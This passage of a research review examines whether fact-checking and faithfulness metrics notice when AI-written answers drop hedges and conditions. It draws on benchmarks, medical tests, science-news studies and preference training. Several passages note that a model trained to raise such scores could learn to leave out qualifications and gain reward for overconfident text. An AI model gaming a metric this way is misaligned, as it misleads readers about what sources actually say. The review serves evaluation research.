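Partial credit suits a wrong date better than a wrong condition. In the airline example, TriQua would store "passengers can get a refund" as the core and "if they cancel within a week" as a qualifier. This keeps the two parts together in storage, but the checker would score them separately, accepting the core and rejecting the qualifier, for a score of 50%. The core has no support of its own, because the airline doesn't promise a refund without a condition. A passenger who cancels on the third day gets nothing, so for that passenger VeriScore's 0 is the fairer score.

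The instructions treat hedges differently. They tell the model to keep words such as "may" and "can" inside the relation, so "may cause" stays in the core, and an answer that wrongly replaced it with "causes" would lose the whole core unit. For attributions, the source becomes the subject, as in "critics, described, the film as thrilling". The instructions cover most kinds of qualification, but they exclude predictions and hypothetical statements, which will remove some hedged claims.

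### Qualifications that an answer never states

FActScore and TriQua both measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Only something the answer contains can lower the score. The table applies TriQua's scoring to three answers about France, assuming the original sentence is correct.

| Answer | Supported units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments | 3 of 3 | 100% |
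| 64.5 million in 2016, excluding overseas departments | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 64.5 million | 1 of 1, if the checker accepts it | 100% |

The last answer gives neither limit and can score as well as the first. It also scores higher than the second, which gives a wrong date. A model trained to raise such a score could learn to leave limits out.

A strict checker would reject the last answer, because a population figure that excludes some departments isn't the population of the whole country. But the checker has to find that limit in the evidence, since the claim doesn't mention it. If the missing qualification is only a date, the shorter claim may still be true, and then it should count as correct in a precision score.

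Liu and colleagues describe two ways to penalise short answers. SAFE sets a target number of facts, K, and also measures recall, the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1. VeriScore later adopted the same idea. This rewards longer answers regardless of which facts they contain, so an answer could leave out the airline's deadline and get the same recall by giving the colour of the planes instead. VeriFact compares the answer with a list of reference facts. That would catch a missing condition if the list included it, but someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

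### How far the tests cover hedges and conditions

Most of these methods were tested on text in which names and dates matter more than hedges and conditions.

| Method | Text in the tests | How the method handles hedges and conditions | Separate results for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Facts | ChatGPT answers; biographies of people who share a name | no specific step | none |
| DnDScore | biographies | chooses context by Molecular Facts' criteria | none |
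| Claimify | Copilot answers on many topics | removes statements it classes as speculation | none |
| TriQua | biographies; GPT-4 answers on many topics; 1,590 short claims with evidence | keeps hedges in the core and conditions in qualifiers | none |

TriQua comes closest to measuring how often splitting loses hedges and conditions. At least 98% of its claims passed its entailment check, which covers these losses. Liu and colleagues had the judge label each failure by type, but they report only the total for all types.

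Researchers have also trained programs to measure how well a splitter works. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns that a splitter can give an answer credit for a false birth date by changing it to one that passes the check. Two of Huang's measures would in principle catch lost qualifications. "Correctness" is the share of pieces that the original text entails, so it should fall when a splitter drops a condition. "Completeness" is the probability that the pieces together support the original, so it should fall when a splitter drops a date.

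Huang's program classified 99% of the test pairs correctly, but the pairs were easy because Huang took the incorrect pieces from elsewhere in the same set of split texts. A program can learn to reject an unrelated claim without learning that "causes" is different from "may cause".

### Keeping conditional claims whole

The most direct evidence on conditional claims comes from medicine. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a checker does better when related clauses stay together. Earlier researchers had split 276 answers to medical questions into 5,755 short claims, which physicians had labelled true or false. Annotators regrouped these claims into 2,524 "snippets" that kept, for example, a laboratory value with its normal range or a recommendation with the finding it depended on.

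GPT-5.4 then judged both versions without seeing the rest of the answer. The table gives its F1 score for detecting false claims on the three types of snippet that combine several short claims.

| Type of snippet | Number | Short claims | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or conditional chain | 225 | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| Conclusion with its premises | 321 | 0.391 | 0.442 |
| List of features or causes | 1,008 | 0.293 | 0.353 |

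Causal and conditional chains gained the most. Iqbal and colleagues explain that "A because B" can be wrong even when A and B are each plausible, and a checker given A and B separately can't assess the link. It would also miss a recommendation attached to the wrong threshold if it were given the two separately.

The snippets were also more clearly worded than the short claims, so the researchers rewrote the short claims for clarity without grouping them. For causal and conditional chains, this rewriting produced only about a quarter of the gain. They attribute the rest to grouping, although grouping also changes how many units are false, which can affect F1 by itself. They don't report conditions separately from causes, and they have no category for hedges.

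The gain from snippets depends on the checker. When a program formed the snippets instead of people, Llama 3.3 70B's overall F1 was 0.235, compared with 0.316 for short claims. When GPT-4o could see the question and the full answer, short claims did better than snippets for causal and conditional chains. The checker could then find the missing condition in that context, so there was less reason to keep the clauses together.

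A checker could avoid any problems that splitting causes by judging each claim whole. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with TriQua's splitting on the 1,590 short claims, each of which came with evidence. Judging claims whole gave a higher overall F1 with all five models they tried, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

That comparison partly reflects mistakes in the reference labels. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but the labels and the whole-claim check had accepted. TriQua was too strict in 20 cases. In another 23, the claim contained an overstatement, a wrong scope, an unsupported modifier or garbled wording, and TriQua had flagged the unsupported part.

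## Tests of whether faithfulness checkers notice lost qualifications

A faithfulness checker has to detect that "causes" is a stronger claim than "may cause", whether it splits an answer into short claims or reads it whole. Researchers have tested checkers on wrong names, dates and events for years, but few tests include a lost hedge or condition. Results from those few suggest that such losses are hard for both people and models to judge.

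### How the main kinds of checker work

A summary misstates a report if it changes "The coating may reduce rust" to "The coating reduces rust." A chatbot makes a similar error if it shortens a tenancy agreement's "Tenants can keep a dog if the landlord agrees in writing" to "Tenants can keep a dog." In both cases, the source neither entails nor contradicts the shorter sentence.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers train these models on sentence pairs labelled by people. SummaC, a checker from 2022, uses one to compare the sentences of a summary with those of its source. The correct label for both errors is "neither". If the model assigns that label, a checker that requires entailment would reject them, but one that rejects only contradictions would accept them.

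The model may also get the result wrong, especially when two sentences share nearly all their words. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a simple program to predict whether a summary was faithful from surface features such as word overlap. All six checkers they tested did much worse on summaries whose surface features pointed to the wrong answer. A summary that has lost only a "may" is probably one of these difficult cases.

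In question-based checkers such as QuestEval, one model writes questions about a text, another answers them from both the summary and the source, and a program checks whether the answers match. Questions written from the shorter sentences would include "What does the coating reduce?" and "What can tenants keep?" The answers from both texts are the same, "rust" and "a dog", so the checker misses both errors.

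Questions written from the source can reveal more lost qualifications. For example, "When can tenants keep a dog?" has an answer in the agreement but not in the chatbot's sentence. A similar question for the hedge would be "According to the report, how certain is it that the coating reduces rust?", but these programs are unlikely to write it because they usually build questions around names and nouns.

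Many developers now use a language model to check faithfulness. In RAGAS, a toolkit for testing retrieval-augmented generation, a model lists the statements in an answer and checks whether the retrieved passages support each one. The faithfulness score, like FActScore, is the share of supported statements.

DeepEval, another toolkit, has a score with the same name. But *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) explains that this score measures whether an answer's claims contradict the passages, so a claim can pass without any support. The table shows what each method should do with the two errors.

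| Method | Detects the lost "may"? | Detects the lost "if" clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model that requires entailment | yes, if it labels the pair correctly | yes, if it labels the pair correctly |
| Questions written from the answer | no | no |
| Questions written from the source | probably not | yes, if it asks when tenants can keep a dog |
| Model judge that requires support | yes, if it reads "support" strictly | yes, if it reads "support" strictly |
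| Any method that looks only for contradictions | no | no |

Even when a checker detects the error, the score may barely change. If an answer contains ten statements and one has lost its condition, the RAGAS score falls only from 1 to 0.9. A checker that splits answers into statements may also drop a condition during the split.

### How the definition decides the score

Bal and Puhan compared five ways of finding passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them with DeepEval. The average faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five methods. When the researchers gave the model no passages, the score rose to 0.978, because the answers had nothing to contradict.

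Elsewhere in the same paper, Bal and Puhan describe the measure as whether the context supports every claim. By that definition, answers written without context should have scored close to 0. The researchers call the 0.978 an artefact and advise reading faithfulness alongside other measures. One of these, the answer's relevance to the question, fell from at least 0.658 with passages to 0.287 without them. But an answer could lose every hedge and still score high on both measures. "The drug causes headaches" is as relevant to a question about side effects as "the drug may cause headaches", and it doesn't contradict a source that says "may".

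RAGAS can be too strict. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, used it on 20 responses to questions that the supplied material only partly covered. RAGAS scored every response below 1, including the five in which Mohammadi had found no unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the material and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Treating any score below 1 as a fault therefore meant rejecting all 20 responses, which matched Mohammadi's labels only on the 15 that did contain unsupported claims.

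A checker this strict could also penalise good answers to conditional questions. If a tenant mentions that the landlord has agreed in writing, a chatbot can correctly reply "Your landlord has agreed, so you can keep the dog." But a checker that compares the reply only with the tenancy agreement might reject it, because the agreement doesn't mention this landlord's consent.

Some researchers don't count omissions as unfaithful. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes an offline, phone-based medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren gave several models relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions and counted an answer as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or added a medical claim they didn't support. An answer that only left something out was not counted as unfaithful because it "invents nothing". Ren measures omissions separately, as a matter of helpfulness.

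According to one passage in the assistant's guideline collection, staff should withhold or delay magnesium sulfate if the patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflexes or produces too little urine. If an answer gave the dose but none of these conditions, Ren's definition wouldn't settle whether a judge should pass it as an omission or decide that an unconditional instruction to give the drug goes beyond the source.

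The rule also affects which system looks more faithful. Ren tested the assistant's model with its original instructions and with new ones that told it to give more concrete guidance. The last column adds back the omissions.

| Instructions | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Omissions | Unfaithful by Ren's rule | Unfaithful if omissions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 28 | 63 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
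| New | 44 | 55 | 26 | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Under Ren's rule, the original instructions produced more faithful answers than the new ones, but the new instructions did better when omissions were also counted. Ren's figures include omissions of all kinds and don't show how many were missing conditions. They also cover only answers that a first program, Lynx, had flagged as possibly unfaithful.

How strictly the judge checks answers against the sources can matter even more. Ren had GPT-5 recheck samples of 50 answers that Lynx had passed to estimate how many errors Lynx had missed. For one set of answers from a large Qwen model, the estimated share of unfaithful answers rose from 1% to 96%. Ren rejects the higher figure because long answers often contained sound medical details that were not in the three passages supplied. But Ren's rule counts an unsupported medical claim as unfaithful even if it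 is sound, so the 1% figure may be far too low.

### What public benchmarks measure

Developers compare checkers on public benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact, which combines several datasets of model-written text that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The tests in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used a version of the checker MiniCheck that ranked first on LLM-AggreFact.

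*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) points out that such benchmarks convert several annotation schemes into a single yes-or-no label. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a checker notices lost qualifications, which may be rare in the benchmark.

Mohammadi describes three other benchmarks that test how well models stay within the material they are given. RGB tests whether a model declines to answer when the retrieved passages contain no answer. FaithEval gives models passages that lack the answer, are inconsistent or contradict known facts. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, from 2026, grades evidence on five levels, one of which covers partial support. All three score one answer per question and vary the quality of the evidence. None is designed to test whether an answer keeps qualifiers such as "may" or "most" when the evidence is good.

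### Tests that change the wording of summaries

The clearest way to test a checker is to change one thing in a text and see whether the score changes. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) did this in *BUMP* with 889 pairs of news summaries. Crowd workers added a single error to each original summary, and the researchers ran 12 automatic measures on both versions. The measures date from 2022 or earlier, but researchers still used some of them, including BARTScore and SummaC, in 2025.

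Ma and colleagues tested how often each measure gave the faulty version a lower score than the original, and how well its scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries across the whole set. BARTScore, which estimates how probable a summary is given its source, did best on the first test, giving the faulty version the lower score 92% of the time in the larger of two groups of pairs. On the second test, it scored only 60%, where 50% is chance.

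BARTScore therefore usually scored the worse of two versions lower, but its score for a single summary did not show whether that summary was faithful. This matters in practice because a user normally has one summary and no corrected version to compare it with.

BUMP has seven types of error. Six cover the wrong action, the wrong person or thing, and the wrong time, duration or place, each split by whether the error uses information from the article. The seventh is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing. No type covers hedges or conditions. Errors of time, duration and place come closest to scope restrictions, but workers introduced a wrong detail, whereas models usually delete a correct one. BARTScore detected about 86% of time, duration and place errors, compared with 93% to 97% of errors about people and things.

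One pair does involve certainty. A worker changed "has signed a new five-year deal" to "is considering signing" one, and the summary's score fell on 8 of the 12 measures. When another worker changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the same summary, the score fell on all 12. This is only one example, and the edit makes a settled fact uncertain, which is the reverse of losing a hedge.

Ramprasad and Wallace compared how checkers scored unfaithful summaries after people corrected the errors and after GPT-4 made harmless rewordings. A good checker should raise its score after a correction and leave it unchanged after a rewording. Several checkers' scores changed more after rewording than after correction. QuestEval's scores didn't meaningfully improve after corrections. With most of the others, adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised the score at least as much as fixing the error.

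Two checkers, MiniCheck and UniEval, often gave lower scores when a rewording used a negative. One such rewording changed "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day to "did not realize" the test was not on that day. If a rewording that keeps the meaning can change the score this much, the effect of a missing "may" would be hard to distinguish from noise.

GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers prompted to rate each summary, was the most reliable of the six, but it sometimes rated summaries using what it had learned in training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, the model rated a true summary that the altered article didn't support above a false summary that the article did support. With unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases.

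The same tendency could make a judge miss lost hedges. Suppose an early study concluded that smoking may cause lung cancer, and a summary says the study found that smoking causes it. A judge trained on decades of later research might accept the summary because smoking does cause lung cancer, even though the summary misreports the study.

Mujahid and colleagues extended this approach to long documents, using science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. Most of the checkers they tested can't read a whole document at once. For each summary sentence, a program therefore finds the K most similar sentences in the source and adds the w sentences on either side of each. The checker scores the summary sentence against each of these extracts, and the program keeps the highest score:

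score of a sentence = highest of its K scores

The score for the summary is the average over its sentences.

Taking the highest score works for simple facts, which need support from only one place, but not for exceptions. Suppose page 2 of a museum guide says "Members enter free" and page 9 says that members pay at weekends. A summary that says "Members enter free" gets a perfect score from page 2, and the program ignores any lower score from page 9. A larger w adds nearby sentences, but it won't reach from page 2 to page 9.

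GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. All six checkers scored some of the edited versions differently. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it did poorly on negatives that left the meaning unchanged, especially in the court judgments. All the checkers were less reliable on sentences that condensed information from many parts of a document, where a qualification is also easy to lose.

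One of the seven edits shortened the summary further. Mujahid and colleagues treated any resulting change in score as a weakness in the checker. But shortening a summary can remove hedges, so some of the lower scores could have been correct. The researchers used an entailment model to check that the edits preserved the meaning, but that model could also have missed a lost hedge.

BUMP and the two later tests therefore provide no direct measure of how often checkers detect a lost hedge or condition.

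### Tests that include lost qualifications

Some 2026 tests include changes to conditions or certainty. In CondRelBench, by Anuyah and colleagues, models often misjudged claims with missing or altered conditions. The certainty judge built by Belem and colleagues usually recognised when findings had been restated with more certainty, but its task was easier than that of most checkers because it only had to compare two matching sentences.

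Mohammadi's test is small but closer to ordinary use, with 30 cases about UK immigration, study abroad and software tools. In each case, a user asks a three-part question, and the model receives reference material that covers one, two or all three parts. A judge then labels each part of the response. One label marks parts that the model answered from the material but with an unsupported claim added. Under the judge's instructions, dropping a qualifier, such as turning "may" into "will" or "most" into "all", counts as adding an unsupported claim.

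Models told to use only the source material rarely invented facts, and most of their remaining errors overstated what the material said. In one case, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered the user's question about using one with an unqualified "No". In another, the material said "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test, and the model wrote "the score needed is 6.5".

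When Mohammadi scored the same responses with two Claude models, the share of such errors depended heavily on the judge. The table gives the percentage of covered parts that each judge marked as having a claim added by the responding model.

| Model that answered | Told to use only the material? | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 25 | 56 |
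| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 26 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 8 | 19 |

When Haiku judged its own answers, the instruction seemed to have almost eliminated added claims, but Sonnet still found them in one in six of the covered parts. Haiku may favour its own writing, but it was also much more lenient than Sonnet when judging Llama's answers, so general leniency probably explains most of the difference.

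Mohammadi also labelled samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's labels. In the first sample, before Mohammadi introduced a label for added claims, the two sets of labels matched on 28 parts (a kappa of 0.89). In the second, with the new label, they matched on 18 (0.45). In the third, with clearer rules, Haiku's labels matched Mohammadi's on 20 parts (0.52) and Sonnet's on 22 (0.61). The samples contained different responses, so the new label may not explain all of the fall in agreement.

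The judges weren't always at fault. Among the ten disagreements with Haiku in the third sample, Mohammadi decided on re-reading that Haiku had missed three strengthened claims, but that three other parts were close paraphrases with nothing wrong. In another case, which involved a dropped "most", Haiku's reading was better than Mohammadi's own. These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and so few parts, but they show that a judge's good agreement with people on whether a model answered a question is weak evidence of how well it detects lost qualifications.

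### Errors and disagreements in human labels

Developers usually rate a checker by how often it agrees with human annotators, so errors the annotators overlook can distort the rating. Most benchmarks have one human label per summary, which should be "unfaithful" if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang and colleagues tested whether annotators apply this rule.

Five open models judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. Each summary then received two overall scores, the lowest of its sentence scores, which follows the strict rule, and their average, which gives partial credit. A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one gets 0 by the first method and 0.67 by the second.

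On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average sentence score than with the lowest for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The differences were often modest. On HaluEval, for example, the largest model's correlations were 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the lowest score.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrong 0 makes the lowest score 0 but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had marked unfaithful in summaries that annotators had labelled faithful, and found that the models were right about 61. The errors in those 61 sentences included overstatement, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how often.

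A further analysis found that annotators' labels for single sentences also followed the average score of the shorter claims inside each sentence more closely than the lowest score. An annotator may therefore accept a sentence with three correct details and one missing condition. A checker that correctly rejects the sentence is then marked wrong, and training a checker on such labels makes it equally lenient.

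Annotators also disagree with each other. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, argue that some summaries have no single right label because they are faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. Linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts then settled the final labels, classing 131 as ambiguous. Agreement (kappa) on whether a sentence was ambiguous was only about 0.40 before the experts settled the labels, and about 0.73 in the final data.

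The researchers list 16 causes of ambiguity. One of these, decontextualization, includes removing important qualifications and presenting hypothetical events as facts. It belongs to a group of context problems that accounts for 34% of the ambiguous sentences, or about 45. That group also includes sentences that merge separate facts, so fewer than 45 may have lost a qualification.

Koupaee and colleagues' example of a context problem is a news summary about medical cannabis. The article reports good evidence that cannabis relieves chronic pain and some other symptoms, but "limited or no convincing evidence" that it works for conditions such as depression and epilepsy. The summary applies the second statement to medical cannabis in general. They call this ambiguous, but I think "unfaithful" is the better label, because the summary drops the restriction to certain conditions and most readers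 would conclude that there is little evidence for cannabis as a treatment for anything.

Koupaee and colleagues recommend excluding ambiguous sentences before measuring a checker's accuracy, and they found that checkers agreed better with people after this step. Excluding a sentence makes sense when it has two possible grammatical readings. But if researchers also exclude sentences that have lost a qualification, the benchmark will no longer test for that error.

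Koupaee and colleagues have a related category for the opposite problem, summaries that are too vague to evaluate. In one example, a study found that people who exercised for at least 150 minutes a week had a 37% lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and the invented summary reads "Research suggests that being active may have health benefits." An entailment model would probably pass this summary, since the study supports its much weaker claim.

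### Model judges that mark down hedged answers

A judge may also penalize hedges themselves. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing the facts. Five models, including GPT-4o, then judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows how often two of them accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

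| Judge | No added phrase | Phrase of confidence | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

Human judges judged answers by whether they were right, with or without the phrases. In a separate comparison of a stronger and a weaker model, adding expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to the weaker model.

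These judges are now old, and the larger ones were less affected. The test also measured correctness against a reference answer, and the hedges expressed the answering model's own doubt rather than a source's. It therefore doesn't show that a judge would give a summary a lower score for copying "may" from its source. If a judge did have that bias, it would give a higher score to a summary that dropped the word, and developers who used its scores to choose or train a model would get one that drops more hedges.

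### Checklists with questions about certainty

A developer can ask the judge directly about certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* tests a checklist of 30 model-written questions about summaries, grouped under five headings. Six of the questions are under "Certainty Calibration", and one under another heading is whether the summary omits "a critical qualifying condition, limitation, or exception". A similar checklist for answers to questions covers added hedges as well as lost ones, since it includes qualifiers that the evidence doesn't support.

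The judge scores a text from 1 to 10 on each question, and a program averages the scores under each heading. A small neural network, trained on human-labelled English examples, turns the five averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The researchers then tested the system in other languages. The table gives the system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts) with a large Qwen3 model as the judge.

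| Texts | Plain request for a verdict | Checklist, judge gives the verdict | Checklist, trained network gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on retrieved passages, four languages | 76.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| News summaries, eight languages | 70.1 | 74.3 | 74.9 |

Most of the gain on news summaries came from the questions, while nearly all of the gain on answers came from the trained network. The gain also depended on the judge. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the full system scored only about 0.3 points higher than a plain request on either set.

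These results are for the whole checklist, so they don't show whether the questions about certainty helped. Removing only the questions under "Certainty Calibration" wouldn't settle this, because each of the other four headings also has at least one question about presenting something uncertain as fact. A better experiment would remove the certainty questions under all five headings, then compare the full and reduced checklists on pairs of texts that differ only in a hedge or a condition.

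Averaging can also hide a lost condition. If a summary scored 10 on five questions under a heading and 1 on the sixth, about omitted conditions, its average would still be 8.5. The network could learn to treat 8.5 as a warning, but only if the people who labelled its training examples marked such summaries as unfaithful.

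## Evidence on why models drop qualifications

Models may drop qualifications because human writers do, because training on people's preferences rewards confident text, or because a short answer has little room for them. These causes can act together, but each should produce a different pattern. If models imitate human writers, they should distort claims most in the genres where people do, even before any preference training. If preference training is the cause, a model should drop more qualifications after it than before. If lack of space is the cause, a model should keep more qualifications when it can write more. Belem and colleagues tested another explanation, that models strengthen the claims they believe, and found no meaningful support for it.

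### Imitation of human writers

Language models learn to write by predicting words in huge collections of human text, including press releases and news stories about science, many of which exaggerate. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and with 668 related news stories.

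The researchers counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, making stronger claims of cause and effect from studies that had found only a correlation, or making claims about people from research on animals or cells. Their scale for causal claims ranks "might increase cancer risk" below "can increase" and "increases", so a press release that dropped "might" counted as exaggerated.

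*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the percentage of relevant texts that contained exaggeration.

| | Advice | Cause from correlation | Animals or cells to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases, 2011 | 40 | 33 | 36 |
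| Press releases, 2014–15 | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| News in 2011, after an exaggerated press release | 58 | 81 | 86 |
| News in 2011, after an accurate press release | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| News in 2014–15, after an exaggerated press release | 49 | 82 | 72 |
| News in 2014–15, after an accurate press release | 60 | 16 | 9 |

News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release did, except for advice in the later sample. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice explains the exception. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press office added a warning not to eat too much, the warning counted as exaggeration.

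These are correlations, so they don't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from press releases. Press officers and journalists may each be inclined to overstate the same findings. *Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) examined 23 press releases about genetics and 71 related news stories. The press releases already lacked qualifying details and used phrases such as "fat gene", and the news stories showed no clear trend towards stronger claims about what genes determine. But when the same researchers later asked genetics experts to rate the accuracy of such claims, the experts rated press releases as more accurate than news stories, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News*.

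Exaggeration can also start in the original research paper. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found that press releases about trials tended to emphasise a treatment's benefits, and linked this emphasis to how researchers had worded the conclusions of their abstracts.

### Whether models distort claims as journalists do

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Wührl, Wright and colleagues compared about 800 findings from papers with matching sentences from news stories and tweets. People with degrees in the relevant fields labelled the texts. The stated causal relation differed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. In about half of the pairs, the report was more general than the paper.

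In one example, the paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy dieting. The report broadened fathers to parents and adolescents to "kids", and replaced the correlation with a hedged causal claim that talking to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. A model that had learned from such reports might also broaden claims, make them causal and add hedges.

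Certainty rose in about 33% of pairs and fell in about 27%. Scope changed more consistently in one direction, especially on Twitter, where 67% of reports were more general than the paper and 17% were more specific.

The 60% figure is probably too high. Annotators rated the certainty of each text separately on a four-point scale, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.20). With so much disagreement, two equally certain sentences will often get different labels. Wührl and colleagues also left out pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper. Belem and colleagues, who compared sentences side by side, found a figure of only 23.9% for news sentences from the same collection, SPICED.

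By that measure, models asked for a news style changed certainty about two to three times as often as the journalists did. Imitation can explain why this request caused more distortion than a request for a paraphrase, but it doesn't easily explain why the models changed certainty so much more often than the journalists. The models may exaggerate features that distinguish news from other writing, such as the phrase "scientists have discovered".

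Human writing also varies so much that a model imitating it could learn either caution or exaggeration. In both British samples, most press releases about correlational studies did not strengthen the causal claim, but the rest did.

### Overstatement and hedging in research papers

Models also learn from research papers, where claims can go further than the evidence supports. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models found the evidence for each claim in the rest of the paper, then scored the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the peer reviewers' comments.

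The researchers rewrote one paper's claim several ways, keeping the evidence the same, to test whether wording alone changed the score. A model trained on the earlier scores gave 0.85 to a version claiming to "formally prove" an effect, because the paper's evidence was experimental. It gave 0.1 to a more modest version beginning "Our observations suggest".

Claims with higher scores more often used words such as "fully" and "guaranteed", while expressions of uncertainty were uncommon at every level. Training data made up of such papers would therefore contain many confident claims and few hedges. But the scores come mostly from other models. Two human evaluators checked 30 claims each, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62). The study also didn't test whether training on overstated papers makes a model overstate claims.

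Hedges have become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared 16,754 conference papers from before the release with 28,192 from after it. The combined frequency of ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words of abstract. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

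Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common, and that a decline in hedges alone is consistent with editing by language models. This argument is weak because authors can stop writing "may" without writing "prove" more often.

The fall in hedging could have other causes. Jang and colleagues compared different papers from different years, not the same abstracts before and after a model edited them. Research topics changed over the period, and a paper that reports test scores may need fewer hedges than one that proposes an explanation. James and colleagues cite studies that found hedging was declining in academic writing before ChatGPT, including one of psychology papers from 1970 to 2016. A count for each year from 2020 would help show whether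 the fall in machine learning papers began before ChatGPT.

The size of the fall is another reason to doubt that language models explain all of it. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts had lost every hedge and the rest had stayed the same, hedging would have fallen by about 22.5%, almost exactly the drop observed. Models rarely remove every hedge, so they could explain the whole fall only if researchers at these conferences used models much more than the estimate suggests. That is possible, since the estimate covers all of computer science and the conference papers run to 2025.

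### Preference training

Developers have usually trained chatbots in three stages. First, a base model learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called instruction tuning. In the third stage, preference training, people choose between pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose confident answers, the chatbot may learn to avoid hedges.

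In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of GPT-3 and prompted them to indicate how certain they were. The base and instruction-tuned versions used expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure") more often than expressions of certainty ("I'm certain"). The preference-trained version used expressions of certainty more often.

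The researchers also compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found a similar reversal overall, though the smallest chat model still expressed doubt more often than certainty. The chat versions had received both instruction tuning and preference training, so only the GPT-3 comparison, which used one model at each stage, separates their effects.

Zhou and colleagues then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They scored different ways of answering questions about capital cities.

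| Form of answer | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
| With an expression of certainty | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| With an expression of doubt | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

The reward model penalised doubt most, but it also scored plain answers much higher than emphatic ones. When a claim loses its "may" in a summary, it becomes a plain statement, the form with the highest score. Readers also take plain statements as certain. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. They relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

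However, a capital city is a settled fact, so a hedge makes the answer less useful. Penalising "maybe" there doesn't show that the reward model would penalise a summary for copying "may" from its source.

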